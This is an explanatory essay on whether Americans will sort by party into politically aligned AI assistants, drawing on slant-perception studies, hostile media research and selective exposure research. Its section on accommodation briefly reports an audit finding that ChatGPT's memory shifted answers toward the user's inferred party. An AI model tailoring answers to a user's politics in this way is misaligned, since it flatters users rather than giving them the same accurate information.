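# Will users sort into politically aligned AI assistants, and what follows for neutrality

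## The argument that users will sort by politics

Partisan sorting among AI assistants means that supporters of different parties use different assistants, whatever the cause. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose chatbot product such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok, not the language model it runs on. People who distrust a newspaper or television channel can switch to one that suits their politics, and they can do the same with an assistant. Whether they will is an open question. It matters to companies that train their assistants to be politically neutral, and to anyone who hopes that people who disagree about policy can at least check the same facts. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where two large parties make the sides easy to tell apart, so it may not apply to countries with many parties.

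A conservative who supports the death penalty and a liberal who opposes it might each ask an AI assistant whether the United States should abolish or retain it. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study that its author ran with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. The researchers put this question to several models and showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans. Respondents saw a strong left-wing slant in the answer from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They rated Gemini's answer as neutral and the answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. If both users get an answer like Qwen's, the liberal may not notice the slant, while the conservative may shrug, argue, or try another assistant.

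Those ratings measure perceived slant, the tilt that readers report seeing in an answer. A lean is a consistent tilt of an assistant's answers toward one political side, as measured by a stated test. An assistant can have one without the other, and perceived slant, rather than a lean, would lead the conservative to switch to another assistant.

### How an assistant acquires a lean

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. That text overrepresents the opinions of people who write and publish a lot. The model learns from it which arguments usually accompany which questions. At this stage it can continue a text in almost any political voice, so any political leaning it has is closer to a default than to an opinion.

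Developers then train the model on judgments of its answers. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the first model toward answers with high predicted scores. The raters may be people or other AI models. This process can produce a political slant even if nobody asks for one. Suppose that, 55% of the time, raters prefer a death-penalty answer that stresses wrongful convictions to one that stresses justice for victims. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the gap in score between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training carried to its optimum multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how firmly the developer holds the model to its starting point. If β is 0.1, a model that initially gave the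 two answers equally often would end up giving the favored one about 88% of the time. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but they illustrate how a slight majority among raters can become a strong tendency in the finished model.

Finally, the company adds standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. These can tell the model to present both sides, withhold opinions or distrust certain sources, and the company can rewrite them in an afternoon. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, points out that the products people use differ substantially from the bare models most audits test, because the products include such instructions and tools for looking things up. An audit of the bare model can therefore miss a political lean in the assistant.

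Outsiders have a hard time establishing how much each of these stages contributes to a particular assistant's lean. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University, points out that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources the models draw on.

### The premises

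The argument that a lean, or the appearance of one, will divide users by party has four premises:

1. Users perceive political bias in assistants.
2. Users prefer sources that agree with them.
3. Assistants differ politically, or companies can make them differ.
4. Politics weighs enough in the choice of an assistant to overcome habit, quality and price.

If all four hold, partisan sorting follows. Harm does not follow yet. Two groups who use different assistants to write code and plan dinners, and who get the same unemployment figures from both, have lost very little. To reach damage to shared factual ground, meaning the factual claims and ways of checking them that people on opposing sides both accept, the argument has to add two more premises:

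5. The sorted assistants disagree about facts.
6. Users believe what their assistants tell them.

An argument with this many premises is fragile. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would put sorting at about 24% and harm at about 12%. The premises are surely not independent, since a company that advertises an assistant for conservatives may also persuade conservatives that other assistants are biased. Sorting could also happen for reasons outside the argument. An assistant built into a social network will tend to have users who share the politics of that network's members, whatever its answers are like.

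The study behind *AI's Political Architecture* offers fairly clear evidence that users perceive bias. It covered models released by late summer 2025, and respondents on average rated all the major ones except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans saw more of this slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models compared. The same ratings count against the claim that assistants differ politically. A conservative who left one assistant over its answer on the death penalty would probably have switched to another that leaned the same way. Grok, whose owner Elon Musk is a well-known critic of "woke" AI, got the most left-leaning score. However, those models are now more than a year old, and the weaker claim that companies can make assistants differ is much easier to defend, because companies can quickly rewrite an assistant's standing instructions.

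The study also counts against the idea that users want assistants that agree with them. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted. This is encouraging for neutrality but not conclusive, because people may not choose a product the way they rate answers in a survey, and they may call an answer unslanted partly because they agree with it.

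The assistants on sale in 2026 show little sign of dividing into political camps over facts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, assessed 2,400 election-related prompts and responses across six default consumer models. Some prompts were leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 91% of the English-language answers to these questions rebutted the premise and about 1% supported it. No model consistently accepted the premises. An assistant built for one political side might answer differently.

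*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 U.S. adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 7% trust chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government, the lowest share for any of the 15 sources. Another 71% trust them only a little or not at all. But people still use sources they say they distrust. In the same poll, 42% get information about the government from social media at least once a day, though only 12% trust it a great deal or quite a bit.

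### How common political use is

The best general figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots, about half of them daily. Of all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%, counting independents who lean to either party).

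Estimates of how many US adults use AI for election information are much less settled. The Algorithms+Elections Project puts the range at 8% to 40%, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), and the high one from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Polls on related questions appear in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), which draws on a Change Research survey of registered voters, and in Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*.

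| Source | Date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Going first to a chatbot to check whether midterm news is true | 4% of adults |
| Van Green | October 2026 | Using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections | 8% of adults |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | May 2026 | Being very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% of registered voters |
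| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Getting information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly | 22% of adults |
| Carter Center survey, cited by the Algorithms+Elections Project | 2026 | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% of adults |
| Verasight | September 2025 | Ever using language models to inform themselves about politics | 47% of adults |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the surveys asked. A question about one election is narrower than a question about politics, and a question about current use excludes people who tried a chatbot once. Change Research asked about intentions and recruited its sample through digital advertisements and text messages, whereas Pew uses a panel of randomly selected adults.

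The answer format also matters. When Gottfried and colleagues asked for a yes or no, 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots. An earlier Pew survey, from August 2025, offered a scale of frequency. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 9% chose "often" or "sometimes" and another 16% chose "rarely". The total of 25% is higher than the later 13%, even though chatbot use was growing. Evidently many people who rarely get news from chatbots answer no when the only alternative is yes. The gap between polls narrows when the frequencies match. In Verasight's data, about 24% use language models for politics at least once a week, close to the 22% that AP-NORC found for information about the government.

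Occasional political use is therefore widespread, but deliberate use for an election is still uncommon and is mostly a search for facts. Of the 8% in Pew's October survey who did this, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Only 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Usage logs show a similar pattern. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis in which Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined queries to Grok and conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and factual questions far outnumbered requests for a judgment. Neither collection is a random sample of users, so the range is only a rough guide.

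These proportions make it doubtful that politics matters enough to determine which assistant people use. If at least four in five queries are about something else, a user who switches assistants over politics must also use the new one for those other tasks. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, through an hours-long session with ChatGPT about his ballot. Johnson already used it to plan meals and look for jobs. He usually votes Republican, except when the candidate is part of the Make America Great Again movement, and describes himself as left on immigration, so it is not obvious which partisan assistant would suit him.

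Users who switch assistants may also get less accurate answers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, as Greenwood reports, the share of accurate and complete answers to ordinary English-language election questions ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cheaper models tended to give less complete answers.

But users can take up a second assistant without giving up the first. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults use any chatbot, but the shares who use each of the seven brands add up to 116%, so the average user has tried or kept more than one. Someone could use ChatGPT for work and recipes and another assistant for political questions. Politics would then have to outweigh quality and habit only for the political questions, which is much more easily met than having to outweigh them for everything.

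### Three possible outcomes

The two users with the death-penalty question could end up in any of three situations. In one, the conservative moves to an assistant with a conservative reputation, and the liberal stays put or moves the other way. This is sorting across brands, and it would show up as a growing difference in party makeup between the brands' users. *AI’s Political Architecture* contrasts a market that would encourage this sorting, in which many models compete on ideology, with one in which a few large models try to appear neutral.

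Alternatively, both users might keep the same brand and get different answers from it. This is called accommodation, which means that an assistant shifts its answers toward the politics it infers or is told the user holds. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on past conversations to tailor later replies, even when the user never asked it to remember anything, and the Algorithms+Elections Project found in a preliminary audit that memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party. Figures on who uses which brand would not show this. Accommodation could happen even if the argument for sorting fails, because it does not require anyone to notice a bias or go to the trouble of switching.

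The remaining possibility is that both users keep using a common assistant, which gives them substantially the same answer. This would preserve a shared reference point, but it would also spread any political lean or error to everyone at once. The assistant's answer on the death penalty would also have to be one that neither user dislikes enough to leave.

A minority of committed partisans could choose different assistants based on their politics while a much larger public kept reading whatever summary its search engine displayed. In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who expected to use a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Most people who read these summaries never chose an assistant.

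## When people see bias against their own side

A user who complains that an assistant is biased against conservatives may be right, but the complaint may also come from hostile media perception, the tendency of people on opposing sides to see the same content as biased against their own side. A liberal may think the same answer is biased against liberals, even if most people consider it fair. A company that wants users from both parties can correct an actual bias by changing its assistant's answers. It can do much less about hostile media perception, because moving an answer toward one side to reduce that side's complaints gives the other side more to complain about.

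### Two audiences for the same broadcast

For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper surveyed 160 registered voters by telephone three days before the 1980 presidential election. Of these, 66% thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw favoritism, 89% thought it worked against their own candidate, including most of Carter's supporters and almost all of Reagan's. The pattern disappeared when the researchers later asked supporters of both men to rate particular newspaper and magazine articles. By then the election was over, and few participants felt strongly about either candidate.

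A more divisive subject came in September 1982, when Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, Sabra and Shatila, after the Israeli army had moved into the west of the city. The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it, usually in groups that mixed the three viewpoints, and then filled in a questionnaire.

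| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = strongly biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = strongly biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

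Both partisan camps saw bias against their own side, so at least one of them must have been wrong about its direction. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the coverage tilted against Israel. Only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli view, while the better informed were midway between the two camps. The researchers did not analyze the broadcasts' content, so they could not determine whether either camp's complaint was justified.

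Within both camps, the students who considered themselves most knowledgeable saw the most hostility. They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, and the two traits were so closely linked that the researchers could not fully separate their effects. Together with the failed attempt after the 1980 election, this suggests that hostile media perception occurs mainly among people who know and care a lot about an issue. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and occasionally looks up a candidate may never experience it. The users most likely to see hostility probably also ask the most political questions.

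### The size of the effect and its relative form

Later research found the effect in many settings, though it was usually weaker. Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.296 (95% confidence interval 0.223 to 0.367) between people's side and their judgment of the coverage, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, criticizes that analysis for its statistical methods and for mixing experiments with general surveys. Krismer's own meta-analysis included only experiments in which both sides judged the same controlled material. Across 46 results from 23 studies, the average gap between the two sides was 0.67 standard deviations (interval 0.42 to 0.93).

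The two estimates agree better than the criticism might suggest, since a correlation of 0.296 corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations between camps of equal size. If ratings follow a bell curve and the gap is 0.67 standard deviations, then in about 68% of random pairs with one person from each camp, each person will find the coverage less friendly to their own side than the other does, compared with 50% by chance. The gap in the Beirut study was about 2.3 standard deviations, judging by the test statistic that Vallone and colleagues report. That study shows how far apart committed people can be on a bitter subject, but it is a poor guide to the typical case.

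News and assistants' answers are often not neutral. For such material, researchers use a version of the concept called relative hostile media perception, which Krismer traces to a 2001 paper by Albert Gunther and colleagues. Both sides see the content as leaning the same way but disagree about how far. A conservative might place an answer on the death penalty four points left of neutral, while a liberal might place it one point left, and only the conservative would be likely to mind. Krismer found no significant difference in size between the relative form and the original one.

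### Why partisans disagree about the same text

One explanation is that partisans hold the content to different standards. Someone who believes the evidence overwhelmingly favors one side will think a report is unfair if it gives both sides equal weight. In the Beirut study, the camps still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for how favorable each participant thought the content was. An assistant that gives one paragraph to each side of the death penalty debate could likewise seem unfair to a committed user, even one who accepted every sentence in the answer.

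The Beirut students also disagreed about what the broadcasts contained. Ariyanto and colleagues (2007) report that four earlier studies, including the Beirut study and one by Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004), found no support for the idea that people remember attacks on their own side better than defenses of it. They point to research suggesting that partisans notice and remember the same content but classify more of it as hostile. Vallone and colleagues had doubted that classification was the full explanation, because each camp also expected neutral viewers to turn against its side. But that expectation fits this explanation too, since someone who classifies a passage as hostile to their side would naturally expect it to sway neutral viewers against that side.

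People also judge a text by its source. Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt showed people with firm views on genetically modified food the same text as either a newspaper story or a student's essay. Gunther told the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college that partisans saw the text as biased against them only when they believed it came from the mass media, where many other people would presumably have seen it. An AI assistant has a mass audience but writes each answer for one reader. Users who treat it as a private adviser might be slower to see bias against their side than users who worry about the answers everyone else is getting.

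### What a complaint of bias may reflect

Politicians from both American parties have given users another reason to complain. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, note that President Donald Trump has frequently called AI "woke" and has issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and that the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that computers automate human bias. Trump's order made Democrats fear that AI could start tilting to the right, according to Schaul (2026) in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

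A complaint of bias may reflect a real lean in the answers, hostile media perception in the reader, or something a politician or commentator has said about the assistant, which may be accurate. These causes can occur together, but they call for different responses. Retraining can remove a lean, but it may not satisfy a user who dislikes the company's chief executive.

Counting complaints is a poor way to tell them apart. Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans who are satisfied with coverage rarely say so, and that some who complain are only pressing for better treatment. A better test shows the same answers to a broad sample of people from both parties, then changes one thing at a time.

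| What the researcher does | Expected result if there is a real lean | Expected result if perception is hostile | Expected result if people follow a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the assistant's name | Both parties see a tilt in the same direction | Each party sees a tilt against itself | The complaints fade |
| Changes the answers to remove the tilt | Both parties report less tilt | Each party still sees a tilt against itself | Complaints continue when the name is visible |
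| Changes what people hear about the assistant | Ratings barely move | Ratings barely move | Ratings follow the message |

Perceived slant will usually be a mixture of real slant and hostile perception, and comparing the parties' ratings helps to separate the two. When the name is hidden, hostile perception leads Republicans, on average, to rate the answers as further left than a reader with no side would, and Democrats to rate them as further right. The slant that such a reader would see therefore lies between the two parties' averages. If even Democrats place the answers to the left of neutral on average, hostile perception cannot be the whole explanation. If the two averages fall on opposite sides of neutral, the answers could be neutral or lean slightly either way.

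This measure depends on both parties erring toward seeing bias against their own side. It also captures slant as an uncommitted reader would see it, not factual accuracy. Political economist Andrew Hall, who wrote *AI's Political Architecture*, accepts that answers users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that factually correct answers may not seem neutral to them (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

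### Applying the test to AI answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall published the first wave of their study in May 2025. They gave questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies, then collected 180,126 assessments of the answers from 10,007 Americans, or about 250 for each combination of model and topic. Respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Their opinions of Musk or OpenAI therefore had no obvious way to affect the ratings.

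Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the answers of all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in the answers of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. If people had only been seeing bias against their own side, Democrats would have reported a slant to the right. Democrats' ratings, which set the lower limit on the slant, were left of neutral for most companies. This is good evidence that the answers did tilt left as ordinary readers understand the term. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, as relative hostile media perception predicts. The simplest reading is that the answers did lean left and that Republicans overestimated the lean, Democrats underestimated it, or both.

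Respondents perceived OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, and their average ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. A general expectation that AI is left-wing could have shifted every score somewhat, but it could not have produced such differences between unnamed models.

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent, with words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents, especially Republicans, perceived less slant in them, as expected under the test if the lean is real. However, Republicans' interest in using the models rose only modestly. A company that removes much of the perceived slant may therefore win back only a little enthusiasm from conservative users. The modest rise also suggests that slant was not the main thing keeping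 Republicans away.

Audits of the text of answers offer a check that doesn't rely on readers' perceptions, but their results depend heavily on the test. Schaul, for example, tested models for *The Washington Post* under instructions that included a 30-word limit, which leaves little room for the other side's arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test without that limit, and the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%. Without any of the instructions, it fell to 34%.

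### Why everyone seemed to prefer unslanted answers

In the newer wave of the study, from late summer 2025, people in all parties rated unslanted answers highest, but agreement with an answer's slant also raised ratings. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than Republicans and independents did. In each party, the absence of slant raised ratings more than agreement did.

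People may prefer unslanted answers because they value balance in an adviser, particularly on questions about values, where a one-sided answer looks like an attempt to manipulate them. Hostile media perception suggests a less flattering explanation. If a Republican's sense of the middle lies somewhat to the right of a Democrat's, each may call an answer unslanted when it gently favors their own side. Both could then sincerely ask for unslanted answers and want different ones, and two slightly slanted assistants could each have users who praise them for neutrality.

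The experiment with neutral instructions avoids part of this problem because the researchers changed the answers themselves instead of relying on readers to sort them. Respondents considered the neutral versions higher in quality and were more likely to trust them, so at least some of the preference for balance seems to be real. The benefit was larger among Republicans, as one would expect if the original answers leaned left. Making those answers more neutral would also bring them closer to Republicans' own views but move them further from Democrats' views, which may partly offset the appeal of balance for Democrats.

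### The puzzle of Grok

The most surprising scores were for models from xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok. In the first wave they had the second strongest left slant of the eight companies, after OpenAI's, and in the newer wave Grok ranked first. Hall suspected that readers would take this for a statistical accident, so he asked Grok a few more policy questions and again got positions usually associated with the left. Musk's opinions evidently did not carry over into the answers of the versions tested at the time, which is less surprising given that an owner's public statements are a negligible part of what a model learns from.

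Respondents judged Grok's answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, but users know the name and owner of the product they choose. A conservative might well choose Grok because of Musk's reputation and never notice that its answers on school vouchers or birthright citizenship resemble ChatGPT's. If so, users could divide by party between assistants that have nearly the same political lean.

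Both waves predate the assistants on sale in late 2026, so the scores for particular brands are now mostly of historical interest. Schaul's audit in June 2026 found that Grok still cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, but it tested texts, not readers' perceptions. The general results should last longer. Members of both parties can recognize a slant when the assistant's name is hidden, and they disagree more about its size than its direction.

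### Changing the reputation and keeping the assistant

To measure the effect of cues, rather than remove it by hiding the assistant's name, researchers have to keep the assistant the same and change what people hear about it. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this in an online experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. They first looked for beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They chose six that did not all suit one party, and 93% of the people they initially recruited held at least one.

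Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, a ChatGPT model, about one of their mistaken beliefs. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without fabricating evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

- A control group saw only a waiting screen.
- Another group read a general caution that AI systems are not perfectly neutral, with no mention of a political direction.
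- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their own party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, and Democrats about cable news, X and conservative websites.
- The last group read a similar warning with details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump.

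The details about Altman were true and the photographs genuine. The researchers selected different facts for each party, much as a hostile politician would.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among participants who read the warning about training data and by 0.86 among those who read a stronger warning that also mentioned Altman. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 40% for the stronger one. The stronger warning had a larger effect on the share of participants who gave up their belief altogether or switched to the economists' view, reducing it by more than a third, from 34.4% in the control group to 22.1%.

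The general caution made no detectable difference. People apparently discount an assistant for being biased against them, but not much for an unspecified bias.

Participants were randomly assigned to groups, and the model and its instructions were the same in every group. The differences between the groups therefore can't be explained by a lean in ChatGPT or by the kind of people who distrust it. In the control group, more Republicans than Democrats thought ChatGPT was biased against their party, as one would expect after years of talk about "woke AI". The warnings increased that belief in both parties, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Democrats came to suspect ChatGPT of favoring the right, while Republicans suspected it of favoring the left.

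People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, with little sign that they were more dismissive. They seem to have been defending their side against an opponent. That may be better for shared factual ground than indifference, because someone who argues is still paying attention to the evidence. But it also means that an accusation made before a conversation can take away much of an assistant's influence, even if all its answers are accurate. The effect did not differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, so it may extend well beyond the committed minority who saw the most hostility in the Beirut broadcasts.

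The result most relevant to sorting is that the stronger warning made participants less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions on economic and political issues. Their stated willingness after the conversation was 0.20 standard deviations lower than that of unwarned participants. If one warned and one unwarned participant were picked at random, the unwarned one would be more willing about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The effect is small, but it came from a single screen of text, and politicians can repeat their accusations for years.

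People who are less willing to use ChatGPT again may not switch to another assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not offer participants an alternative or track what they did afterward. Someone who no longer wants ChatGPT to challenge their politics may keep using it for everything else, or may stop discussing politics with assistants. The stronger warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general, by 0.10 standard deviations, so some of the distrust extended to ChatGPT's competitors. A conservative who concludes that all chatbots are biased has little reason to switch.

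The experiment also didn't directly test politicians' accusations. The warnings came from researchers, and participants had one short conversation with a model that was trying to change their minds, which is not how people normally use an assistant. An accusation from a trusted party leader might have a stronger effect, and everyday experience of useful answers might gradually erase that effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention one cue that does ask people to leave a product, the "QuitGPT" campaign, in which left-wing organizers urge people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

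When people can choose between assistants with openly different politics, many choose the one that shares their views. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked a right-leaning one.

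## Whether people choose sources that agree with them

Liberals who pick a left-leaning bot and conservatives who pick a right-leaning one seem to be practicing selective exposure, which means choosing information or sources because they agree with one's existing beliefs. Decades of research on news audiences suggest that the tendency is real but usually modest. It is easier to see when people choose between labeled options in an experiment than when they browse the web at home. Choosing an assistant partly resembles both situations, so neither kind of evidence settles how users will behave.

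### Agreement, avoidance and habit

Selective avoidance means shunning information or sources that disagree with one's beliefs. It differs from selective exposure, which means seeking out agreement, because a person can enjoy agreement without minding disagreement. One experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) gave participants a choice between talking for three minutes with a real supporter of the opposing party and spending three minutes reflecting on mortality. Neither option offered political agreement, so anyone who chose to reflect on mortality was avoiding the conversation rather than seeking agreement.

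Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, tested whether people seek out stories that support their opinions and avoid ones that challenge them. The participants were 727 readers of two partisan news sites, AlterNet on the left and WorldNetDaily on the right. Each saw headlines and short excerpts from five current stories about an issue that interested them, and ticked the ones they wanted to read. They also rated how much they expected each story to support their opinion and how much they expected it to challenge it, on scales from 2 to 10. Each extra point of expected support multiplied the odds of picking a story by about 1.28. Each extra point of expected challenge multiplied them by about 0.94, a small effect that Garrett could barely distinguish from zero.

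People also didn't abandon a story when it turned out to disagree with them. They spent about 9% longer on it for each extra point of challenge they found, compared with 2% for each point of support. Garrett suggests they may have spent some of that time looking for flaws. About three-fifths of the participants called themselves strong partisans, roughly three times the national share, so ordinary readers probably avoid disagreement even less.

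An echo chamber is an information environment in which a person sees almost only views they agree with. Selective exposure doesn't always produce one, because someone who reads two articles they agree with for every one they disagree with still sees plenty of opposing views. People can also end up in an echo chamber without choosing it. Iyengar and Hahn (2009), in *Red Media, Blue Media*, give the example of high-income voters who hear more Republican messages because their friends and neighbors are disproportionately Republican.

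Habit can also look like a preference. Iyengar and Hahn expect that people who start out picking sources they agree with will come to open them automatically, whatever the subject. People can therefore keep using a source they chose for its politics years ago, even after the politics have stopped mattering to them. But habit also keeps people using whichever product they started with, and people who began using ChatGPT for homework or recipes did not choose it for its politics.

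### Why agreement attracts people

The classic explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behavior. People who have committed to an opinion look for support to relieve or prevent this discomfort. Psychologists usually test this by having participants state an opinion or make a decision, then offering them a list of article titles, half supporting their position and half contradicting it.

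Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined the results of such studies and found that people preferred information that agreed with their views by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. According to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, the analysis covered 91 studies, and the average is equivalent to choosing 1.92 supporting items for every contradicting one. About 34% of choices were therefore of contradicting items. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that it was good news that people look at opposing information about one time in three.

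The preference for agreement varies a good deal around the average. Hart and colleagues found that it was weaker when the issue had little to do with people's values, when they held their opinion weakly, and when they had just read something that supported their opinion. People who felt confident in their opinion were also less selective, presumably because they expected to withstand a challenge. The preference reversed when opposing information helped with a current goal, such as preparing for a debate. A user who asks an assistant about the death penalty to defend a firm moral position should therefore be more selective than one who has to write a balanced essay about it.

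People may also choose agreeable sources because they believe those sources are more accurate. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people consider opposing news sources less trustworthy and less accurate. Even someone who cares only about the truth can come to trust agreeable sources more. Suppose a user is 90% sure that crime has risen in their city, and thinks a new assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the assistant agrees that crime has risen, the user should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 62%. If it disagrees, they should lower it to 26%. This reasoning is sound, and it leads people with different starting beliefs to trust different assistants.

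Dissonance and doubts about accuracy affect sorting differently. A user who finds political disagreement unpleasant can keep the assistant and stop asking it about politics, while one who concludes that it gets facts wrong also has a reason to stop using it for medical and tax questions. But the user has many chances to regain trust in the assistant on matters they can check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

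Group loyalty affects which sources people prefer, even when accuracy does not explain the preference. In a working paper for the research network CESifo, Bauer and colleagues found that participants gave 33% more weight to guesses from members of their own group than to guesses from another group, a difference they attribute to who the source was.

People can also choose sources to signal loyalty to others. *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure to partisan information* (Moore, Dorison and Minson, 2023) tested this in five experiments with 3,598 participants, whose choices could earn them money. People changed which information they selected when others would see it, and observers sometimes rewarded them for it. The reward depended on whether the observer belonged to the same group, how one-sided the selection was, and what kind of task the observer expected to share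 with the person. People making the selections did not anticipate that the task would matter, so they may sometimes display loyalty when it gains them nothing.

Most conversations with an assistant are private, so they do little to signal a user's politics. Users can more easily show others which assistant they choose. Someone who posts that they have canceled ChatGPT tells their friends something about their politics, even if they never asked it a political question.

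### Labeled headlines and tracked browsing

Iyengar and Hahn tested how a source's political reputation affects choice. In the spring of 2006, they showed 1,023 registered American voters headlines from a live news feed. For 772 of them, each headline carried the randomly assigned logo of Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC. The other 251 saw the same headlines without logos. Participants picked one of four stories, or none, in each of six subject areas. Since the stories were the same, a difference between the groups in how often people picked a given story could be attributed to the logo.

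Republicans strongly preferred stories with the Fox logo and picked a given CNN or NPR story only about 10% of the time. Democrats avoided Fox to a similar degree but had no clear favorite among the other three sources. The partisan gap was widest for stories about politics, the Iraq war and race relations. On Iraq and race, it was even wider among people who were more interested in politics.

Even for lighter subjects such as travel and sports, the Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans picked a story. This suggests that political reputation could affect which assistant people choose for everyday tasks. A conservative who prefers Fox for vacation ideas might also prefer a conservative assistant for planning the vacation. But clicking on a different headline takes almost no effort, whereas switching assistants means learning a new product and perhaps accepting worse answers.

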